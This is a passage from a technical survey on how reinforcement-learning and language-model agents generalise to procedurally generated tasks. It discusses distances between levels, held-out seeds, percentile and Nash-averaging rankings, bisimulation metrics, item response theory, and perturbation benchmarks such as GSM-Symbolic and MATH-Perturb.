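
The best throw varies smoothly with $c$ in every row. The policies score about the same on new levels from the training range, because a policy can always copy the throw from a nearby training level. Their scores differ only on parts of the range that the researcher left out of training.

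### How close is the nearest training level?

If levels are defined by one parameter that runs from 0 to 1, 500 evenly spaced training levels are about 0.002 apart, so a new level is at most about 0.001 from the nearest one. If a policy's return changes by at most 10 per unit of the parameter, its returns on those two levels differ by at most about 0.01. The test score is then almost the same as the training score.

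With ten parameters, the 500 levels are much farther apart. If each level had an equal ten-dimensional cube to itself, the cubes would be $500^{-1/10} \approx 0.54$ wide. Just trying every combination of a high and a low value would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ levels. If the distance between two levels is the largest difference in any one parameter, a new level can be 0.27 from the nearest training level. The same limit of 10 per unit then allows the return to change by 2.7, so if returns lie between 0 and 1, any return is possible on the new level. Restoring the spacing of 0.002 would take about $10^{27}$ levels.

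Most new levels would still fall within the range of the training levels. If a researcher draws 500 training levels and one test level uniformly at random, the test level has a 2 in 501 chance of being the highest or lowest in any given parameter. The chance that it falls within the training range in all ten parameters is $(499/501)^{10}$, or about 96%. A test level can therefore be inside the training range without being a near copy of any training level.

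Only parameters that affect what the agent should do count towards the distance between levels. If eight of the ten parameters change colours that the agent ignores, the 500 levels are about 0.045 apart in the other two.

### How small can a failure be?

Suppose a policy fails throughout a region that covers 1% of the task space and succeeds everywhere else. The chance that 100 random test levels all miss this region is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 levels. The failure is also hard to detect from the average score, because the policy's true score is 99% and the standard error with 100 levels is about one percentage point.

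Smoothness limits how small such a region can be. Suppose the success rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per 0.01 of distance and is zero on some level. It must then be below 50% on every level less than 0.05 away. With one parameter, this weak region is at least 0.1 wide, or 0.05 at the edge of the range, so if tests across the whole range are less than 0.05 apart, at least one will fall inside it. In a rugged space, the weak region could be narrower than any gap between tests.

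This protection disappears as parameters are added. With ten parameters, smoothness guarantees only a weak region the size of a cube 0.1 wide in each parameter. That cube fills one ten-billionth of the space, so a few hundred random tests would almost certainly miss it.

### Procgen's held-out seeds

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to expose memorisation. In one experiment, agents played a fixed sequence of levels and went back to the first level whenever they failed. In most games, they became competent on the first several levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

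In Procgen, agents train on a standard set of 200 levels at the easy setting and 500 at the hard setting. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because agents begin to generalise at around that number.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the sets grew, and closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the training score. They suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, so that what an agent learns on some training levels helps it with others.

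A larger training set could shrink the gap by putting a training level closer to each test level, or by making memorising individual levels less useful than learning a rule. Knowing how many parameters matter would help to decide between these explanations. Going from 500 to 10,000 levels reduces the spacing from 0.002 to 0.0001 with one parameter, but only from 0.54 to 0.40 with ten. If a game varied in ten important ways, near copies would still be rare at 10,000 levels, and a closed gap would be good evidence that the agent had learned a general rule. Procgen identifies levels only by their seeds, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

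Scores on held-out levels can't show why an agent occasionally fails. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen's levels are solvable, so a few may be impossible. If an agent fails on 1% of levels, those levels may all be impossible, or the agent may lack a skill that they require.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues argue that generators controlled only by a seed give researchers too little control to study specific kinds of generalisation. Researchers can change the number of training levels, but they can't choose test levels that differ more from the training levels in a particular respect without labelling the generated levels or modifying the generator to expose its parameters. They recommend generators that let researchers control the main factors and leave the remaining details to chance.

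Such a generator allows three kinds of test. *Interpolation* uses parameter values within the training range, and *extrapolation* uses values outside it. *Combinatorial interpolation* combines values the agent has seen separately but never together. In Kirk and colleagues' example, training varies friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. Setting both to 0.5 then tests combinatorial interpolation.

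Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as testing inside the *convex hull* of the training contexts, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Under this second definition, their own example of combinatorial interpolation is extrapolation. The training contexts form an L, and its convex hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity always add up to at least 1.5. The test sets both to 0.5, which adds up to only 1, so it falls outside the triangle.

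Whether a test counts as interpolation depends on how the researcher describes the task, just as smoothness depends on the choice of distance. For example, the researcher could describe sliding on flat ground by friction times gravity, because an object slows down at a rate proportional to this product. The product is between 0.5 and 1 in training. When friction and gravity are both 0.5, it is only 0.25, so an object with the same initial speed slides twice as far as it ever did in training. When friction is 1.25 and gravity is 0.8, friction is outside its training range, but the product is 1, so the object slides exactly as it did when both were 1.

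Seed-based tests avoid this problem because they don't need a description. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a competition that used Procgen, contrasts coping with a shift to a different domain with "true generalization across a task distribution". Random seeds are the right test for predicting an agent's average score on a generator's levels, however rugged the space. For scores between 0 and 1, the average over 1,000 independent random levels has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.043 of the true average. This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on any Lipschitz constant.

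Kirk and colleagues want held-out seeds to become the standard test throughout reinforcement learning, where researchers have often tested agents on the same environment they trained in. But they consider held-out seeds a weak test of generalisation if the agent can train on all the other seeds, because the test then shows little more than whether the agent memorised its training levels. Held-out seeds are best for estimating an agent's average score, but to find which changes make it fail, it is best to control the environment's parameters.

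### Controlled shifts in Avalon and SEGAR

In the survival game Avalon, each task's generator converts a difficulty between 0 and 1 into factors such as the width of a gap. Albrecht and colleagues tested agents on 50 worlds per task. For most tasks, they set 20% of the worlds to the maximum difficulty and spread the rest evenly across the range. An agent that always succeeds up to a difficulty of 0.5 and always fails above it would therefore score 40%, compared with 50% if all the worlds were evenly spread.

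Albrecht and colleagues also trained agents on 16 basic tasks, such as climbing and jumping, and tested them on new worlds for those tasks and on four tasks that combine several skills. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the average human player scores 1, agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm scored 0.247 on the basic tasks and 0.027 on the combined ones.

Another experiment suggests that this result reflects the difficulty of the combined tasks rather than a failure to combine familiar skills. Agents that trained on all 20 tasks, including the combined ones, still scored only 0.016 on the combined ones, so practising them didn't help. The comparison isn't perfect, because these agents divided the same amount of training among more tasks. But the combined tasks are clearly harder, with up to four obstacles in a row. An agent that gets past a quarter of single obstacles would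 get past two in a row about 6% of the time and four in a row about 0.4% of the time, even if it combined its skills perfectly.

Albrecht and colleagues replaced six test worlds because no human player had managed to complete them. Only one was impossible, and the other five were very difficult. Replacing five worlds out of 1,000 hardly affects an average, but an agent is most likely to fail in worlds like these.

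SEGAR, a two-dimensional physics simulator, lets researchers choose a probability distribution for factors such as an object's mass, charge and position. Hjelm and colleagues used it to compare the generalisation gap with the Wasserstein distance between the starting configurations of the training and test tasks. Across all their experiments, the gap grew with this distance, and the correlation was statistically significant ($p \approx 0.000015$).

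The pattern was less consistent within groups of similar tasks. When training and test tasks came from the same distribution, the easiest tasks showed no clear trend, and the trend was weak at best for tasks with extra objects or with surfaces such as sand. When the test tasks came from a harder distribution, the gap was considerably larger, but it didn't always grow with distance.

Distance may not have caused the trend. The experiments compared within one distribution differed in the number of training levels. Adding levels brings the training set closer to the test set, but it also gives the agent more varied practice, and either could reduce the gap. Hjelm and colleagues also removed results that were three or more standard deviations from the mean. This makes a general trend easier to see, but in a rugged space it could remove the sharpest failures.

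### XLand's held-out tasks

Stooke and colleagues designed XLand's test set to cover chosen features evenly. They grouped games by competitiveness and by *balance*, which measures whether the players' goals are equally hard, and took the same number from each group. They also spread the games evenly across numbers of options and predicates. They sampled worlds evenly from the early and late stages of world-agent co-evolution, and added worlds with central islands or narrow passages, which they had rarely seen.

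Random sampling can miss rare kinds of game. When Stooke and colleagues generated 1,000 games at random, none had extreme values of competitiveness or balance. Sampling evenly across the range of these properties includes the rare kinds, but it also changes what the average score means, because rare kinds then count as much as common ones.

They also warn that arbitrary sampling could hide the smoothness of the space through *aliasing*, which happens when samples are too far apart to capture each rise and fall. Suppose an agent's success rate varies smoothly between 0% and 100%, with a peak every 0.1 units. Tests at random positions a few units apart would give scattered results, as if the space were rugged. Tests exactly 0.1 units apart, starting at a peak, would all give 100%, as if the space were flat, although the true average is 50%.

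Stooke and colleagues used a validation set to compare agents during training. To keep near copies of test tasks out of it, they say they excluded games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set, but the appendix they cite gives no threshold. According to the appendix, they made a set of unique games, counting games that differ only in object colours as the same, and divided it between validation and testing. They divided a set of unique worlds in the same way.

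The appendix also gives no minimum distance for training tasks. The generator rejected a training world only if it collided with a validation or test world, and a training game only if it collided with a validation or test game, including after a change of colours. If "collided" means "matched", a training game could differ from a test game in a single predicate state, and a training world from a test world by one floor on one tile.

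The colour rule catches some near copies that a distance threshold would miss, because XLand's distance can place two goals far apart even if they differ only in the colour of an object. The rule doesn't catch games whose goals differ in only a few predicate states. Using both rules would be stricter than using either alone.

The score on XLand's main test set doesn't show how much the agents' performance depends on having trained on a similar task. This doesn't mean they succeeded by copying, and Stooke and colleagues also tested them on hand-designed tasks, many of which were outside the training distribution or extremely rare in it.

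### Measuring performance against distance

Researchers can check this directly by measuring the distance from each test task to the nearest training task and plotting the agent's score against it. In the throwing example with a gap in training, the copying policy would score 100% up to a distance of 0.01 and 0% beyond it, while the policy that uses the rule would score 100% at every distance. Researchers have to state which distance measure they used, because a test task that is close to a training task under one measure can be far from it under another.

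Distant tasks may also be harder. If an agent trains on gaps of up to 2 metres, a 3-metre gap is both further from its training and harder to jump. Training a second agent on the distant tasks helps separate the two effects, as it did in Avalon. If both agents do badly, distance from training is probably not the main problem.

The plot needs enough test tasks at each distance from the training tasks, and random sampling may not provide them. When the training tasks densely cover the space, nearly every random test task is close to one of them, so the researcher has to remove whole blocks of the space from training. Removing combinations, such as high cliffs with many predators, tests whether the agent can combine conditions it has seen separately.

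### Reporting the worst regions

Stooke and colleagues divide each score by the best that a mixture of their trained agents could achieve, then rank the results and report percentiles. They use percentiles because an average can hide failures in a small part of the space, and the worst score is not much use when one impossible task can hold it at zero.

Stooke and colleagues' final agent scored 112% of this reference at the median and 82% at the 10th percentile, but it earned no reward in 5% of the test tasks. The 10th percentile can't reveal failures this rare. They report that the agent earned some reward in every task that humans could solve, so the tasks where it earned none may well have been impossible. Without that comparison, the 5% could be read as a serious weakness in the agent.

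Percentiles also don't show which tasks the agent fails on, so it helps to report results for each kind of task. In TACL, for instance, the success rate on parkour obstacles was much lower than the average on the hardest routes for legged robots. It also helps to report how bad the failures are. For CartPole, Cho and colleagues reported how many new contexts exceeded the tolerated loss and by how much the worst one exceeded it.

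### Searching for failures

A search can find some failures much faster than random testing. If an agent succeeds at one end of a parameter's range and fails at the other, the researcher can test the midpoint, keep the half that still has a success at one end and a failure at the other, and repeat. Ten tests narrow the location of a change from success to failure to about a thousandth of the range, although each test may need many episodes if the results are noisy. The search finds only one such change, so the agent could also fail elsewhere in the range.

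Varying one parameter at a time can miss failures that need two conditions at once. Suppose an agent fails only when cliff height and the number of predators are both in the top tenth of their ranges, a region that covers 1% of the space. A researcher who varies one parameter while holding the others at middle values will never find these failures. A search that edits several parameters and continues from the lowest-scoring levels has a better chance. FCTS already locates a legged robot's most common failures to guide its training, and the same information would be useful in a test report.

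When some tests come from a directed search, the average should weight each region by its share of the task space. Suppose a researcher suspects that an agent fails in a region covering 1% of the space and spends 20 of 100 tests there. If the agent fails all 20 and passes the other 80, the raw score is 80% and the weighted score is 99%. The raw score makes the agent look much less reliable than it is on typical levels, but the weighted score almost hides the failure, so the report should give the weighted score and the result for the failing region separately.

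## Can agents be compared across task families that differ in smoothness?

Two agents can have the same generalisation gap and very different abilities, because the gap depends on how much harder the test tasks are than the training tasks. Suppose two generators build courses with a ditch to jump, up to 10 metres wide in one family and up to 2 metres wide in the other. Researchers train an agent on each family and test it on ditches wider by a tenth of the range. Both agents' success rates drop from 90% to 70%, but the ditches are a metre wider for the first agent and only 20 centimetres wider for the second.

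Here a researcher can convert both parameters to metres and notice the difference, but the width of a ditch and the number of predators have no common unit. Even a shared unit may not help, because an extra metre might hardly matter in one family and make every task impossible in another.

### One set of tasks, two rankings

The way a generator encodes its tasks can decide which agent scores higher, even within one family. Suppose difficulty $d$ runs from 0 to 1. Agent A solves every task with $d \le 0.6$ and no others. Agent B solves 70% of the tasks at every difficulty and always fails the other 30%. If a researcher samples $d$ uniformly, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.70.

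Suppose the generator takes a parameter $u$ between 0 and 1 and builds a task of difficulty $d = u^2$. It can still produce every task, but sampling $u$ uniformly yields more easy ones. The share of tasks with difficulty below 0.1 rises from 10% to 32%. A solves every task with $u \le \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$, so it now wins by 0.77 to 0.70. With $d = \sqrt{u}$, easy tasks become rare and A scores only 0.36.

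The ranking can reverse even when the encoding is smooth. When $d = u^2$, difficulty changes by at most 2 per unit of $u$, a modest Lipschitz constant. The reversal is possible because each agent beats the other on some tasks. If A did at least as well as B on every task, A's average could not be lower, however the tasks were sampled.

### Rankings that changed in practice

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared six ways of controlling traffic signals, four of which used reinforcement learning. They scored each method by its average delay per vehicle relative to a simple fixed-time controller, so lower is better. On the single intersection used for the original comparison, the learning method IPPO scored 0.84, which made it look like one of the better methods.

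They then trained and tested the methods on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighting each by how common its type is there. IPPO's score rose to 1.7, the worst of the six, and the two methods that didn't use learning beat the four that did. Each learning method was trained separately for every intersection, so poor transfer between intersections can't explain these results. The methods worked much better at some intersections than at others.

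The weights in this study belong to actual intersections, so describing the intersections with different parameters wouldn't change the averages. A generator of artificial levels has no such natural frequencies, and a researcher who samples its parameters uniformly is implicitly choosing weights.

Jayawardana and colleagues found similar changes in standard control problems. On the usual CartPole task, all four learning methods got the top score of 1.0, but across 576 versions of the task, some methods did worse than others. Testing whole families takes a lot of computation, so they also tried grouping similar traffic tasks and testing one from each group. The estimates were reasonably accurate once they tested half as many tasks as the family contained.

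The people who build the environment can also affect a comparison. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave three AI agents the same eight tasks in two kinds of environment. The pass rate was 68.0% in a company that existed before the tasks were written and 76.7% when experts selected the environment for each task. The agents benefited by different amounts, so the gaps between them changed.

### XLand's normalised percentiles

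Stooke and colleagues designed the percentiles in their XLand results to compare agents across games that offer very different returns. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $g$, they calculate them as follows:

1. Average the policy's return over worlds, and take the lowest such average across the other players' policies and goals.
2. Divide this by the highest value that any mixture of the agents trained so far can achieve. A mixture plays each episode with an agent picked at random, using fixed probabilities.
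3. Sort the normalised scores for all the goals and record every percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers.

One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile up to the 50th and higher at one or more. Stopping at the 50th percentile penalises specialists. An agent that is an expert on fewer than half of the games and earns nothing on the rest scores zero at all of these percentiles.

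Dividing by the best known score removes the units of reward, but the percentiles still depend on how often each kind of task appears. For example, suppose each task is a separate game and a third agent solves all of them, so the best known score is always 1. The table shows the normalised scores of agents A and B at four percentiles.

| Percentile | A, uniform difficulty | B, uniform difficulty | A, $d = u^2$ | B, $d = u^2$ |
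|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25th | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 35th | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the strict rule of dominance at every percentile, B is better when difficulty is uniform, but A is better when $d = u^2$. This contradiction would disappear if B had a 70% chance of solving each task instead of always solving the same 70% of tasks. B would then score 0.7 at every percentile, and neither agent would dominate the other under either way of sampling difficulty.

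Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that their measure still depends on a distribution of tasks. They spread their test games evenly across chosen features, but another researcher could choose different features.

The measure also depends on the other agents. Suppose two one-player games appear equally often. Agent C scores 500 in the first and 250 in the second, while agent D scores 300 and 600. If there are no other agents, the best known scores are 500 and 600. Dividing by these gives C a lower normalised score of 0.42 and D one of 0.60, so D leads at every percentile below the 50th. If a new agent then scores 900 in the first game, D's normalised score there drops to 0.33, below C's 0.42, and C leads at those percentiles.

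Averaging over worlds before calculating the percentiles can also hide a lack of smoothness. An agent that always fails in one world out of ten, but otherwise matches the best known score, would get about 0.9 in every game, so none of its percentiles would show the failures.

### Letting the results choose the weights

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduces *Nash averaging*, which is meant to take the choice of task weights away from the researcher. In this method, one player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the average score, and another chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own mix. An agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one.

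For A and B, the equilibrium puts half the weight on tasks that only A solves and half on tasks that only B solves. Both agents get a rating of 0.5, however the researcher samples difficulty. The researcher has to leave out tasks that neither agent solves, because otherwise the second player would choose only those and both ratings would be zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues present a theorem that adding copies of a task does not change the ratings, but this can fail when there are several equilibria. Suppose again that B has a 70% chance of solving each task. Any mix that puts at most 70% of its weight on tasks that A solves is then an equilibrium. With uniform difficulty, A solves 60% of the tasks, so the most even equilibrium weights all tasks equally, and A is rated 0.60. With $d = u^2$, A solves 77% of the tasks. The most even equilibrium gives those tasks 70% of the weight, so A is rated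 0.70, the same as B.

The ratings don't vary smoothly with the agents' results either. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, an arbitrarily small change in those results lowers one agent's rating from 0 to −1.5.

Nash averaging ranked human players level with the best agents of the time when it was applied to data from 20 agents and 54 Atari environments. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited those agents. They warn that the quality of the weights depends on the set of agents, because the method can detect a difference between tasks only if it affects some agent's score.

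*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that researchers can't give important tasks more weight if the method ignores copies. It also notes that Nash averaging may base its ratings on just a few tasks. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) introduces a newer method that also ignores copies. On Atari games, this method rated agents mainly on hard tasks that at least some of them could solve, so older agents got very low ratings.

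### Distances based on rewards and behaviour

A researcher can also leave the weights alone and try to measure each test's distance from training on a scale that means the same thing in every family. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) says that a smaller distance should ideally mean better transfer, and that researchers should be able to compute that distance before or during the experiment. Distances between raw parameters are easy to compute in advance, but they change whenever someone rescales a parameter.

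A *bisimulation metric* ignores the parameters and compares rewards and transitions. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between state $s$ in one task and state $s'$ in another as

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(p_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\, p_2(\cdot\mid s',a);\, d\big) \Big\}.$$

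The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the next states, measured using $d$ itself. Two states are therefore close only if every action has similar consequences in both, now and later. Re-encoding the parameters doesn't change this distance, and computing it doesn't require trained agents.

Tao and colleagues prove that the best returns from two states differ by at most the distance between the states. They also prove that when a policy that is best in one task is used in another, its return falls short of the best return there by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between matched states.

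The metric can greatly overstate how different two tasks are. In the door grid, moving the door from column 1 to column 2 lowers the best return by 0.14. But an agent that keeps moving down reaches the goal after four steps in one level and never reaches it in the other, so the distance between the starting states is at least $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If we match each position with the same position in the other level, the bound on the loss is at least $20 \times 0.73 \approx 15$, although no return can exceed 1.

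Comparing distances between families also requires putting rewards on a common scale, because multiplying all the rewards in one family by ten makes every distance within it ten times as large. The basic metric requires both tasks to have the same actions, though Tao and colleagues give a version without this requirement. Estimating the distance can also take a very large number of samples. For tasks with 20 states, reward differences of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, Tao and colleagues' formula requires about 600 million samples of each action in each state to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability.

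They also describe a version of the distance that averages over one policy's actions instead of taking the worst action. This version bounds the change in that policy's return, but it depends on the policy. Signed divergence, which measures lost return directly, also depends on the policy.

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares the best actions instead of the rewards. Its *policy similarity metric* counts two states as close if the best policies act alike there and in the states that follow. This distance also stays the same when states are re-encoded, and it doesn't depend on the units of reward. But because it depends on the best policies, researchers often have to estimate it from trained agents.

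Differences in behaviour don't always matter for return. For example, in the earlier grid with reward $cx$, the distance between tasks with $c$ just above and just below zero is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. That is the maximum possible, even though the choice of direction hardly affects the reward in either task.

In the jumping game, the choice of training tasks can also reverse the ranking of two methods. The game has 286 versions, which differ in the position of the obstacle and the height of the floor. Agents trained on 18 of them and were tested on the other 268. When the training tasks were widely spread, the method based on policy similarity solved 33.6% of the test tasks, compared with 17.9% for transfer based on bisimulation. When the training tasks were close together, the policy similarity method solved 9.3%, while the bisimulation method still solved 17.9%.

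### Success against a shared measure of difficulty

Plotting an agent's success rate against difficulty shows where it succeeds and fails, which an average does not. Agent A's success rate stays at 100% up to a difficulty of 0.6 and then drops to zero, while agent B's is 70% throughout. Re-encoding the tasks changes how many there are at each difficulty, but A still does better at every difficulty up to 0.6 and B at every difficulty above it.

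To use such curves across families, researchers need a difficulty scale that covers all of them. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates one from the results. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$, and predicts success with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

An agent therefore has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) adapts this approach from right and wrong answers to agents' returns in generated environments.

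*CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, fitted the Rasch model to results on 250 tasks. For the task of median difficulty, the model predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. It also placed the difficulty of 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability. But because every agent attempted every task four times, the model ranks the agents in the same order as their average pass rates.

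The Rasch model therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement about A and B. If both attempt every sampled task equally often, it gives B the higher ability when difficulty is uniformly distributed and A the higher ability when $d = u^2$. The model assumes that all agents' curves have the same shape and never cross. When this assumption holds, the true order of the agents doesn't depend on the mix of tasks, but the curves of A and B do cross.

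Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, add a measure of *generality* that can distinguish such agents. They group tasks by difficulty, calculate the variance of an agent's scores within each group, and divide 1 by the sum of the variances. Agent A scores the same on all tasks of equal difficulty, so its generality is infinite. Agent B solves 70% of each group, which gives a variance of 0.21 per group and, with ten groups, a generality of about 0.48. Generality measures how closely an agent's failures follow difficulty, not how capable the agent is. An agent that solved only the easiest tenth of the tasks would also have infinite generality.

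All these figures depend on the agents and tasks that produced them, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress. Estimated difficulty may also reflect a mix of whether a task is feasible, how strict the scoring is, how familiar the task is, and chance, according to *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026). No single scale of difficulty fits games in which weaker agents are more likely than stronger ones to succeed, as was the case in four of the 41 Atari games that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analyzed. One of the four was *Tennis*, possibly because a player can avoid a bad score by never serving.

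Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by fixing the scale before testing. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much each question demands of several abilities, and defines a model's ability as the demand level at which its success rate would be 50%. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, on a scale whose levels run from 0 to 5. Adding another model wouldn't change this score. A single number still can't describe every curve. On the earlier difficulty scale, A's ability would be 0.6, but B's would be undefined because its success rate never falls to 50%.

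For generated levels, a simpler option is to run the same reference agent in every family. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) suggests measuring difficulty by the average score of a random agent or of a population of agents. Suppose a reference agent also starts at 90% in both families of ditches, then falls to 60% in the first test and 85% in the second. The two agents being compared have the same generalisation gap of 20 points, but the first agent's drop is smaller than the reference agent's 30 points, and the second agent's is much larger than the reference agent's 5. Repeating the test with several reference agents would show whether this result depends on the choice of reference agent.

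## Do language-model agents respond smoothly to small changes in generated tasks?

The agents in the door grid and on the obstacle courses act on positions, images or sensor readings. A *language-model agent* uses a language model, a program trained to produce text, to answer questions or choose actions. The distance between tasks is harder to define when they consist of text, as many of this agent's tasks do, because changing a few words can leave a problem essentially the same or turn it into a different one.

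### Templates, puzzle generators and game worlds

The simplest generators fill in templates. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics questions with blanks. A program then fills the blanks at random, subject to rules that keep the answers sensible.

Puzzle generators have settings for difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents over 100 generators with separate parameters for difficulty (such as the number of nodes in a graph), structure (such as the number of dimensions) and style (such as the names of variables). *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 environments, each with a single difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. A program checks every answer, and checking an answer can be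 much easier than finding one, as with Sudoku.

Zeng and colleagues design the levels so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort any list of 11 numbers can sort any list of 10. This puts the levels in order of difficulty, but it doesn't limit how much harder each level is than the one before.

In game worlds such as *GTAGym*, researchers can check what an agent does as well as what it writes. *GTAGym* builds each task from a template, parameters and a seed. In an escape task, a user might ask for one to three pursuers who start 20 to 40 metres away and move at 2 to 4 metres per second. The generator saves the values and positions it chooses, so a researcher can reuse the same task. Some success tests have thresholds. For example, an agent that has to follow someone on foot fails as soon as the gap exceeds 20 metres,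 so a slightly faster target can turn success into failure.

Small changes to a task can have very different effects. Suppose the original question is "A pen costs £2. How much do 6 pens cost?"

- **Surface:** the pens become pencils that cost £3. The difficulty should stay the same.
- **Size:** the customer also buys 4 notebooks and 2 bags. The method is the same, but there are more steps.
- **Method:** every third pen is free. The edit is short, but multiplying 6 by 2 no longer gives the answer.

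### Changing names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave the tests to 25 language models. They also wrote versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with an added clause that doesn't affect it. In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

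The table shows the accuracy of three of the models, all from 2024.

| Questions | Phi-3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 originals | 85.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| New names and numbers | 80.7% | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| One more relevant clause | 63.4% | 81.1% | 95.4% |
| Two more relevant clauses | 37.5% | 72.4% | 94.0% |
| One irrelevant clause | 18.0% | 54.1% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drop in the second row as a sign that models partly match patterns from their training data. They found that scores varied less when they changed only names than when they changed numbers.

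The evidence for this drop is weak. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) object that the original statistical test ignores the uncertainty in the score on the 100 original questions. For Phi-3-mini, that score has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and the drop is only 4.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that their results aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

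The variation between the 50 tests is no stronger as evidence. If Phi-3-mini had the same 80.7% chance of answering every question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3.9 points from luck, but the actual figure was 2.9. The new numbers also changed more than the surface of the questions, because they led to slightly more three-digit answers.

Adding one or two relevant clauses hardly changed o1-preview's accuracy but had a much larger effect on the weaker models, so whether success changes smoothly with the number of clauses depends on the model. The clearest failure of smoothness came from adding an irrelevant clause, which lowered even o1-preview's accuracy by 15 points although it left the method and the answer unchanged.

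### A short edit that changes the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared surface edits with edits that change the solution method. Twelve PhD students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from a collection of school competition mathematics, once with each type of edit, changing as little text as possible.

One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random, and asks how likely they are to be sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the new version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle, which is true of one third of the orders, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts, and in some of its wrong answers it treated the new condition as the old one.

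OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% after surface edits and 78.5% after edits that changed the method needed to solve them. For GPT-4o, the figures were 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models did worse on the problems that needed a new method.

Measures of text similarity hardly distinguish the two kinds of edit. Huang and colleagues used a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. For both kinds of edit, the original problem closest to an edited one was nearly always the one it was made from. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply between two problems that are close by this measure.

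The new problems were also meant to be harder, so the drop doesn't show that the models failed to notice the edits. After checking 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues estimated that 40% of o1-mini's mistakes came from reusing a familiar method or assumption where it no longer applied. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimate was 25%. A fairer comparison would use problems that are as hard as the edited ones but don't resemble a well-known problem.

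### Longer puzzles and a disputed collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the size of four puzzles while keeping the rules the same. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, with 25 attempts at each size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. An attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

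The language models' accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, and giving the models the solution method didn't help. Near the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. In one of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the first version of the experiment counted these cases as failures. Here the cliff is in the task itself, as it is when the door in the 5 by 5 grid is filled in. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, but point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes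 only 11 moves.

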